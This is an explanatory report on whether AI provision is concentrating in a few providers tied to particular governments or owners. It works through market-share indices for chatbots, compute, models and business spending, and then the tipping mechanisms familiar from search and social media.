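# Concentration of AI provision in a few providers tied to particular governments or owners, and its consequences

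## The claim, its four parts and the alternatives

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) use it as a service. When they type a question into a chatbot or tell an assistant to book a train, the computing happens in a company's data centre. AI provision is the supply of these services, including the chips and data centres, the models and the finished products. A provider is a company that develops AI models or serves them to others, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States or Alibaba and Tencent in China.

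One claim about the future of AI supply is that a few providers, each answerable to a particular government or a small group of owners, will supply most AI and will stand between people and their news, messages and purchases. The claim combines a 2021 forecast about propaganda with a concern about market structure that economists took up in 2023. It contains several propositions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

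### The layers of AI provision

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describe AI provision as a supply chain with at least five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026, *Global giants in the AI supply chain*).

Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips AI companies use, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them with equipment from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands. Other firms then build the chips into racks of servers, data-centre operators install the racks and connect them to power and networks, and cloud companies sell access to the result, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, described in 2025. The largest buyers of chips are the hyperscalers, the owners of the biggest data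 centres, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought the remaining $47.5 billion.

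Model developers rent or own this computing power and use it to train models on data, some of which they buy from companies that collect and label it. They produce foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other companies can build many different products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Developers mostly sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on machines that the provider or a cloud company runs. Some developers instead release an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own or rented machines.

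Applications sit at the top. A law firm, for example, may subscribe to a contract-review tool. The tool's maker pays a provider for each API request, the provider pays a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make them. The chain is shorter for a consumer who subscribes to a chatbot, because the chatbot's owner usually trained the model as well.

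Several companies occupy many of these positions at once. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI firms worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and in three to four by 2020–24, with some in all five. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little computing power or cloud service to others. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. A firm's share of "the AI market" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer it refers to.

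### Where the idea comes from

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the development of AI. He wrote each year as a plausible sequel to the one before, but expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

In Kokotajlo's story, the internet's many filter bubbles have given way to "a few really big ones" by 2026. This is partly because large ideologies spread more easily than small ones, and partly because the models that promote some ideas and suppress others are expensive to build. Startups and small businesses therefore use Google's models and accept their slant. Kokotajlo imagined a "Christian Coalition" that builds its own email client, social network, payment processor and news aggregator, but has to run them on smaller, older models and falls years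 behind. The internet ends up in four territories, under the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay mostly inside one territory and adopt its opinions. The forecast also includes AI assistants that carry out economic tasks, with an early vision of one that compares prices and buys a USB stick on request.

These territories do not quite match the claim, because two belong to states but the two Western ones belong to political camps, which are neither governments nor owners.

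The forecast as a whole has a good record. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, graded 19 of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 totally correct. But Kokotajlo himself told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his prediction of separate spheres had failed. Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X, but many people on the left stayed, and the split between X and its rival Bluesky never went as far as he had predicted. He kept "huge error bars" on the influence of AI propaganda, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. His verdict applies mainly to the division of the West into two camps, rather than to divisions between countries. China already had a largely separate internet when he wrote the forecast.

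Economists have raised a related concern. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, first circulated in September 2023, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration. The US Federal Trade Commission set out its concerns in June 2023, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles that September, as Korinek and Vipra recount in their revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement in July 2024. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) named data, computing power and models as the three chokepoints through which a few companies could control what others build.

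This literature is mostly about prices, entry and innovation, and seldom covers whose political preferences a dominant firm would serve. Kokotajlo's forecast is about beliefs and treats market structure as secondary. The claim depends on both market structure and beliefs.

### The four premises

The claim holds only if all of the following are true:

1. A few providers supply most AI.
2. Each of them answers to a particular government or a small group of owners.
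3. People reach their news, messages and purchases through them.
4. Leaving them is costly.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so the claim is less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the claim would have a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, because users who cannot easily leave help a leading firm keep its lead. That would raise the claim's chance above 24 per cent, but not above 70 per cent.

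Whether "a few" providers supply most AI depends on what one counts. The OECD's 2026 policy brief on AI markets found that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that the overwhelming majority of leading models came from the United States or China. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 companies worth more than $500 million that produce AI in some form. Nearly 700 are American and around 250 Chinese, against 59 in the whole euro area. Because it shows many firms in few countries, this count supports a claim about governments better than one about monopolies. It also gives a small software company the same weight as Microsoft, so it does not show who supplies most of the AI that people use.

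A jurisdiction-aligned provider is one whose conduct a particular government can direct or strongly shape. Obeying the law is not enough to qualify, or every company would. (The term is unrelated to "AI alignment", which concerns whether an AI pursues the goals its designers intend.) Frost and colleagues note that the market value of Chinese technology companies has fallen significantly since 2020, after the state tightened its rules on competition and data. That is evidence of the government's power over firms, but it does not establish that the firms' models follow a political line. A government can also control who may use a model, which was the issue when two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026. An owner's control rests instead on votes, board seats or founding rights, and may conflict with the government's wishes.

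The premise about news, messages and purchases concerns what people use AI for. An intermediary is a service that selects or rewrites what passes between a user and a source, a seller or another person. An assistant with a modest market share is an intermediary if it selects the headlines its user sees, while a company could sell most of the world's AI used to write software and hardly be one.

How hard it is to leave an AI provider depends on who is leaving. A person who already uses two chatbots, which economists call multi-homing, can drop one in a minute, but a software company has a harder time. According to Brookings, when OpenAI changed the interface to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that depended on it faced costly migrations. The OECD expects that security concerns could raise switching costs further as AI agents become more deeply embedded in companies' IT systems.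 A government whose offices run on foreign models may also need data centres that the country does not have.

Concentration and political alignment can each exist without the other. A company that serves nearly everyone has customers in every political camp and a commercial reason to offend none of them. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI companies were probably hedging between the American factions instead of siding with one. Such a company might be neutral between parties but not independent of the state, because it could give even-handed answers and still have to cut off a foreign customer if its home government ordered it to. Conversely, a country could have a hundred small providers that are all subject to the same censorship law. Its market would be highly competitive by the usual economic measures, but users would find the same subjects forbidden whichever provider they chose.

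### Four outcomes

Four broad outcomes are possible. The first is rival blocs, where a few providers serve each geopolitical bloc, such as American companies in one and Chinese companies in another. The second is single-government supply, where a few companies serve most of the world and all answer to the same state, most plausibly the United States. The third is interchangeable suppliers, where many companies sell services so similar that customers move freely between them. The fourth is national providers, where many countries each have their own.

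| Outcome | A few providers supply most AI | Each answers to a government or a few owners | People reach news, messages and purchases through them | Leaving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Yes, within each bloc | Yes, to different governments | Yes | Yes, above all across blocs |
| Single-government supply | Yes, worldwide | Yes, all to the same government | Yes | Yes |
| Interchangeable suppliers | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
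| National providers | Only within each country | Yes, mostly to the home government | Possibly | Varies by country |

Rival blocs and single-government supply both satisfy all four premises, so evidence for the premises cannot distinguish them. Evidence from third countries can, such as whether people and offices in Brazil or Indonesia use American models, Chinese ones or both. The current evidence is mixed. Alibaba and Tencent are building data centres outside China, and Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, which fits a division into blocs. But the seven most valuable AI companies at the end of 2025 were all American, according to Frost and colleagues' ranking, and Rishabh and Shreeti found that AI firms in most economies other than China invest heavily in American companies. These findings fit single-government supply.

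The argument that suppliers are interchangeable is based on evidence from the model layer. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight over three years, and that a model typically stays in this group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Falling prices make switching worthwhile, though customers may not switch.

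National providers have government support, and Britain, the European Union and South Korea all have programmes to build AI capacity at home. Each country that does this duplicates fixed costs that others have already paid, which Frost and colleagues see as the main trade-off against resilience. Few countries have companies in every layer. Rishabh and Shreeti found that AI firms in South Korea, Japan and Britain concentrate on computing power, while those in the euro area and Canada concentrate more on applications. A government may thus sponsor a national chatbot that depends on foreign providers in every layer beneath the application, including the foundation model and Nvidia's chips.

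## How concentrated AI provision is, from chips to chatbots

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of what its customers use or buy. A supplier's market share is its percentage of the total. To compare whole markets, economists usually combine the shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

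Here s₁ is the first supplier's percentage share, s₂ the second's, and n the number of suppliers. A monopolist has a share of 100, so its market scores 10,000. A market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. A supplier with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten suppliers with 5 per cent each add only 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

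American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, according to the US Department of Justice, which issues them with the Federal Trade Commission. A market split equally among five or six firms would score close to that. If a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that the merger is illegal. (A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a merger of firms with 10 and 6 per cent would add 120 points.) The agencies lowered the threshold from 2,500 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a handbook for lawyers, says the 2023 guidelines still shape merger review. The threshold applies only to mergers, so a company that pushes the index past 1,800 without buying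 a rival breaks no rule by doing so.

How concentrated AI provision appears depends heavily on what one counts. ChatGPT's website had 2.3 times as many visits as Gemini's in October 2026, but only 1.6 times as many individual visitors in September, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The gap is smaller still in the companies' own figures, which include apps and give ChatGPT 1.2 billion users a week and Gemini 950 million a month. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so this comparison understates ChatGPT's lead. One could also count revenue, computing power or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write, and by which developers charge). Anthropic's Claude is a distant third by web visits but, on one estimate, first by business spending.

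### Chatbots

The most regular public figures on chatbot use are estimates of web visits from Similarweb, a web-analytics company. Similarweb combines data from a panel of millions of internet users with data shared by websites and public information, according to the OECD paper *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. Momentic, a marketing firm, uses the estimates to calculate shares for seven large chatbots. The table shows the HHI of those shares in the first and last months of Momentic's series.

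| Chatbot | Share, February 2025 (%) | Squared | Share, October 2026 (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5 | 5,852 | 56.6 | 3,204 |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6 | 31 | 24.7 | 610 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4 | 2 | 11.7 | 137 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 146 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **HHI** | | **about 6,040** | | **about 3,970** |

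The index fell by a third, from a level equivalent to 1.7 equal-sized suppliers to one equivalent to 2.5, but it is still more than twice the American threshold. Most of the fall came from the drop in ChatGPT's share. ChatGPT's visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while Gemini's more than doubled and Claude's grew more than sixfold.

The combined share of the three largest chatbots barely changed, from 94 to 93 per cent. In February 2025 ChatGPT had most of that share, with DeepSeek second. By October 2026 Gemini and Claude had taken a good part of it. Whether the market became less concentrated therefore depends on whether the concern is dominance by one company or by a small group. The index, which had been falling, rose slightly from about 3,840 in April 2026 to about 3,920 in July, according to Momentic's figures.

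The formula also works with countries in place of companies. American companies' share of the visits rose from about 88 to 96 per cent. If all the American chatbots count as one supplier and DeepSeek, the only Chinese one, as another, the index rises from about 7,890 to 9,310. Supply thus became less concentrated by company and more concentrated by country. Part of that rise comes from the starting date, because in February 2025 DeepSeek was enjoying a surge of interest after its launch. From May 2025, when its share had fallen to 6.3 per cent, the country index rises only from about 8,820. (An American company is not automatically a jurisdiction-aligned provider in the sense defined earlier, so the country index measures exposure to one government's law more than obedience to it.)

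Similarweb's own *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows the same trend, though its data end earlier. ChatGPT fell from about 76 per cent of visits in June 2025 to about 53 per cent in May 2026, while Gemini rose from under 9 per cent to 27 or 28, and Claude from about 2 to almost 9. PPC Land reported that Claude's audience also grew in the March 2026 rankings from Comscore, another measurement company, rising 130 per cent since February. The OECD team found that usage rates based on Similarweb data correlate reasonably well across countries with a Eurostat survey (0.63) and with Microsoft's estimates (0.78). Those comparisons concern how many people use chatbots in each country, so they only indirectly support Similarweb's figures for each chatbot's share.

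The omissions matter more than the sampling error. Momentic counts only assistants with a substantial website of their own, so it leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's other apps, and the big Chinese-language assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. If, for illustration, the missing Chinese assistants had 2 billion web visits a month, all to one service, the HHI would drop from 3,970 to about 3,060, still far above 1,800, but the American share would fall substantially, from 96 to 81 per cent.

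The table also leaves out phone apps. In the United States in May 2026, apps accounted for 38 per cent of ChatGPT's combined web and app users, 31 per cent of Gemini's and 60 per cent of Perplexity's. Including them would not obviously make the market look more competitive, since ChatGPT had about 61 per cent of the seven chatbots' American app users that month and 53 per cent of their web users, by Momentic's figures. Its lead on phones may be shrinking, however. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported tracker data showing rivals closing in on its share of both the app and the web markets by early 2026. Copilot's tiny share is probably the most misleading number in the table, since most people use it inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365.

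Other trackers report quite different shares. Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80.5 per cent in September 2026 to 51.6 per cent in October, while Similarweb's moved by less than a point. Momentic's explanation is that Statcounter records how often chatbots send people to other websites. Perplexity, which often links to sources, has 15 per cent on that measure but less than 1 per cent of visits. Statcounter's series may be useful for studying where websites get their readers, but a 29-point fall in one month makes it a poor basis for measuring concentration.

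### Differences between countries

ChatGPT leads in the United States and in 16 of the 18 other countries that Momentic lists. The exceptions are Italy, where Gemini is slightly ahead, and China. The table shows some of these countries, with indices calculated from Momentic's shares. The American figures are for October 2026 and the rest for September.

| Country | ChatGPT (%) | Gemini (%) | DeepSeek (%) | All American chatbots (%) | HHI |
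|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.9 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 99 | 4,460 |
| United Kingdom | 68.2 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 99 | 5,030 |
| Brazil | 65.1 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 98 | 4,960 |
| Indonesia | 49.4 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 98 | 3,780 |
| Italy | 43.5 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 99 | 3,960 |
| Russia | 43.6 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 68 | 3,160 |
| China | 17.7 | 5.5 | 73.2 | 27 | not meaningful |

The Chinese row covers only a small part of the Chinese market because it leaves out Doubao and other domestic assistants that are larger there than DeepSeek. American chatbots' true share is therefore well below 27 per cent.

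Russia has the lowest index of any country outside China because American and Chinese services both have many users there. In the other countries on the list, excluding China, DeepSeek's share is 2.6 per cent or less. Third countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could show whether the world is split into rival blocs or supplied under a single government, and their web users go almost entirely to American chatbots. At this layer, the evidence therefore fits single-government supply, with China as a separate market and Russia divided. However, web visits cannot show whether a Brazilian company's software runs on a Chinese open-weight model, which would be evidence for rival blocs.

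Most visits to the American chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini come from outside the United States, which accounts for 19.5 per cent of ChatGPT's visits and 12 per cent of Gemini's. DeepSeek gets 44.5 per cent of its visits from China and another 10.9 per cent from Russia.

### Computing power

The chip market is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, in 2023, according to the OECD. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the index. The three main cloud companies had 74 per cent of their market in the same year. Both figures are three years old, and Google and Amazon have since installed large numbers of chips they designed themselves.

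Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch tracks purchases of Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon AI chips and converts them into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The count misses some chips, and the conversion uses each chip's maximum speed, which real workloads seldom reach.

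Five owners hold 71 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI puts Google's share at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth. If no company outside the five owns more than Meta, the HHI is between 1,160 and 1,750, however Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divide the other 36 per cent. That is below the American threshold and less than half the score for chatbot visits, so ownership is less concentrated by this measure than the 71 per cent suggests. But all five owners are American, and their combined share is growing. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

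OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Google rents out much of what it owns, so chip ownership doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated how much computing power each of the five best-equipped frontier developers was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working total. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over 1 million H100s and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier divisions of Google and Meta may each have used about half of their parent company's chips. Together the five probably used less than half of the world total. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and systems other than chatbots, such as the software that chooses posts and advertisements on Instagram.

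These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, and predate a year of fast growth. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's total and grow fourfold a year while the total keeps tripling. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Once they held nearly all of the total, they could keep growing fourfold only if chip production and spending sped up, and spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

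AI companies often rely on their rivals for computing power. Google competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Competing chatbots may therefore depend on a smaller number of companies that can raise the price of the computing power they need to stay in the market.

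### Models and prices

Companies have entered the model market quickly. By the OECD's count, the number of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453. Most of these developers are not serious competitors for the best work, so a better guide to competition is the eight that offer the best performance at a given price, which the OECD measures with an index of common benchmarks.

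The fall of nearly 80 per cent in quality-adjusted prices does not necessarily lower bills. An AI agent works through many steps and uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If a task takes ten times the tokens at a fifth of the price per token, its cost doubles.

The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. This is consistent with its indicators, which describe what is on sale and give little information about what people use. The indicators are good evidence that the leading firms face competitive pressure. Evidence on usage has to come from the few places where researchers can observe customers' choices.

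### What software makers and businesses use

The most detailed study of those choices, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), uses data from two sources. One is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models through a single API and shows on its website how many tokens each model handles. The other is Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which provided daily records of individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025.

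The leading developers on OpenRouter changed often. Anthropic had half of all tokens at its peak in early 2025, Google had just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after it released a cheap coding model in late August. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The number of model developers rose from 43 to 85 during the year. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, and the number of developers that keep their models closed stayed at ten from April.

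The market remained concentrated despite turnover. Throughout 2025 the largest developer had between 25 and 50 per cent of tokens and the second between 15 and 30. Concentration was considerably higher within single uses than across all uses combined, because different developers led in different fields. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI of almost 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. Someone who needs a model for one job may therefore face a much more concentrated market than the overall figures suggest.

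OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that OpenRouter's customers were spending a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $75 million a year. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Programming made up almost half of OpenRouter's recent usage, and its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so turnover there is probably faster than in AI provision as a whole.

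Even on OpenRouter, customers did not treat models as interchangeable. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced usage of the previous Claude model almost one for one, while usage of rival models hardly changed. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark. Demirer and colleagues also studied open-weight models hosted by several companies, where buyers choose between sellers of the same model. A 10 per cent price cut was associated with only about 11 per cent more usage. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices, but one would expect usage to respond more strongly to price in a true commodity market.

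It is hard to establish whether customers use several providers at once, known as multi-homing. Fradkin examined four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with invented characters, and found that all four used a mixture of models. Both coding apps relied most on Claude, with Gemini a strong second. However, these findings show multi-homing only at the level of the app. An app with thousands of users can show a mixture even if each user sticks to one model.

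The Azure records, which follow individual firms, show that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent two years later. But most of the firms with several models still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimenting with alternatives rather than relying on several models. The records cannot show how many firms depend on one company. Almost all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so a firm could use several models and still have only one provider. The records also leave out purchases made elsewhere, so a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon looks as if it used only OpenAI.

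The OECD team concluded that consumers who visit a smaller chatbot almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well. Many people try a chatbot and then stop using it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that 45 per cent of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25 per cent earlier.

Spending shares would be the best guide to the business market, but independent figures are scarce. Demirer and colleagues observe that earlier research on companies' use of AI relied almost entirely on surveys, several of them by venture-capital firms. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) repeats widely quoted figures, according to which Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent and Google's rose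 from 7 to 21 per cent. These figures deserve some caution because they appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

The direction at least is plausible, because Rijo reports that about 45 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from API sales, which don't appear in web visits. If the spending shares are roughly right, the HHI for 2025 is between 2,770 and 2,910, lower than for chatbot visits but well above 1,800. For 2023 it was at least 2,690. The leading supplier lost nearly half its share and another company took the lead, but the market did not become clearly less concentrated.

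The same source suggests that few individual customers made that change abruptly. In the past year, 11 per cent of business teams switched providers, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* concludes that companies seldom replace one developer with another and more often add a second. A newcomer can therefore gain a large share of a growing market even if few customers leave the incumbent.

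## Whether AI will settle on a few firms, as search and social media did

Tipping occurs when a market with several rivals settles on one or a few because an early lead helps a firm extend that lead. Korinek and Vipra describe how this usually happened with digital platforms. After a first mover showed that a business was possible, rivals entered quickly and competed fiercely, often for years and at a loss. Investors funded the losses in the hope of monopoly prices later. Eventually the losses became unsustainable and most of the companies gave up, leaving one or a few that could charge those prices.

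Falling prices, new entrants and frequent changes of leader are weak evidence about how concentrated AI provision will become, because platform markets also had these before a few firms came to dominate them. It is more useful to examine what widens a lead. Some of the mechanisms that worked in search and social media are weaker in AI, but AI also has a new one.

### Fixed costs and room for rivals

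A search engine has to crawl and index the web before it can answer queries, a fixed cost that is about the same for a thousand users as for a billion. Foundation models have a similar cost structure. Training is very expensive, adapting a model to a particular use costs much less, and each answer costs little. One model can also serve many industries, so its owner can spread the training cost over programmers, copyeditors and people planning a holiday. But the cost of staying at the frontier rises unusually fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power to train frontier systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years.

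A simple model shows why the growth rate matters. Suppose that N equal firms share yearly revenue R. Each has a gross margin m, the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and must spend F a year to stay at the frontier. A firm earns mR/N before fixed costs and survives only if this covers F, so:

N ≤ mR/F

If total revenue is $100 billion, the margin is 40 per cent and each firm's fixed cost is $10 billion, the firms have $40 billion between them to cover fixed costs, so four can survive. If revenue then doubles while each firm's fixed cost grows 2.5-fold, only three can survive. The table repeats that step. All the figures are illustrative.

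| Step | Revenue ($ billion) | Fixed cost per firm ($ billion) | mR/F | Firms that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 62.5 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 800 | 156 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 391 | 1.6 | 1 |

By the last row, the market is sixteen times its original size and supports only one firm. Whether the number of firms rises or falls depends on whether revenue or costs grow faster. If revenue grew 2.5-fold and the fixed cost only doubled, the market would support five firms after the first step instead of three.

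Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the market for foundation models or the cost of training them will grow faster, and later figures leave this unresolved. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that payments for access to foundation models tripled in 2025 to over $37 billion. Training costs have historically grown at close to that rate, and if both continued to do so, the number of firms would stay roughly constant.

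The margin is an input to the model, but margins shrink when firms compete on price. With the starting figures and a margin of 20 per cent, only two firms survive. Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. At a margin that low, no firm would survive without money from elsewhere. Google and Meta have advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have investors.

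Smaller developers have found it harder to keep up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

The fixed cost is also partly a choice, because a rich leading firm can spend more on its next model and so raise the standard its rivals have to match.

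The most important omission is cheap imitation. A follower can copy published methods, train on a leader's answers or start from an open-weight model, and stay a few months behind for much less than F. If imitation cost $1 billion a year, the follower would need only $2.5 billion in revenue at a 40 per cent margin to cover it, or 2.5 per cent of the $100 billion market. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that allegedly matched GPT-4 at a tenth of the training cost (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, *Contested Ground*, 2025). A market could therefore have two or three firms at the frontier and dozens just behind.

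Imitation can also reduce the number of leaders. If followers took a fifth of the revenue and pushed the leaders' margin down to 30 per cent, the leaders would have $24 billion for fixed costs, enough to cover only two of them. So far the followers have probably taken little revenue. Brookings cites research that found closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in quality.

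### User data and network effects

Search engines learn from clicks. If most people who search for a phrase skip the top result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. This loop was central to the US government's case against Google, in which a federal court ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. One of Google's ranking systems trains on 13 months of user data, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, according to the court's ruling, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

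The feedback loop from user data seems weaker in AI. A click is a simple sign of whether a search result was useful, but a chatbot's user may end a conversation because the answer was perfect or because it was useless. Asoni and colleagues argue that such complex feedback makes it hard to design a system that improves itself as efficiently as search does. Korinek and Vipra likewise say that user conversations supply some training data but are not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

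Google provided a partial test, since it had more search data than anyone. If that data gave a chatbot a large advantage, Gemini should have given better answers than its rivals. Amit Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case against Google, found no evidence that it did, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, also in Tech Policy Press, argued that he had dismissed real advantages in the data Google can use for training. Mehta's finding is about search data, so it is less informative about whether ChatGPT's enormous number of conversations helps ChatGPT.

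A network effect exists when a service becomes more useful as more people join it. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, and a better-designed rival without those friends was of little use. Even so, Facebook had displaced an earlier leader, MySpace. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, later bought Instagram and WhatsApp, which also had large networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued over both purchases and is now asking an appeals court to revive the case, as Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reported.

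A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gains almost nothing directly from its other users, so Korinek and Vipra, like Asoni and colleagues, consider network effects much weaker in AI than on search and social media platforms. This could change if chatbots become places where buyers meet sellers. Shops and software makers would connect first to the assistant with the most users, and those connections would attract more users. OpenAI took an early step in that direction in November 2023, when it let outsiders build customised versions of ChatGPT. A year later, they had built more than a hundred thousand.

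### Defaults and distribution

A default is the service that a device or browser uses unless the owner picks another. Google pays Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. In the remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that the contracts covered about half of all US search queries, and that those queries brought in user data and the advertising revenue that helped pay for the next round of contracts.

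How much the payments matter is disputed. According to the Department of Justice, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that banning them could move up to 38 per cent of the market to rivals, including 18 percentage points on Apple devices and 13 on Android. Google replied that no phone maker or browser developer had wanted a different default, and that it already had 80 per cent of queries before the period at issue. Mehta concluded that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly, but he also credited the quality of Google's search engine and Microsoft's failure to establish itself on phones.

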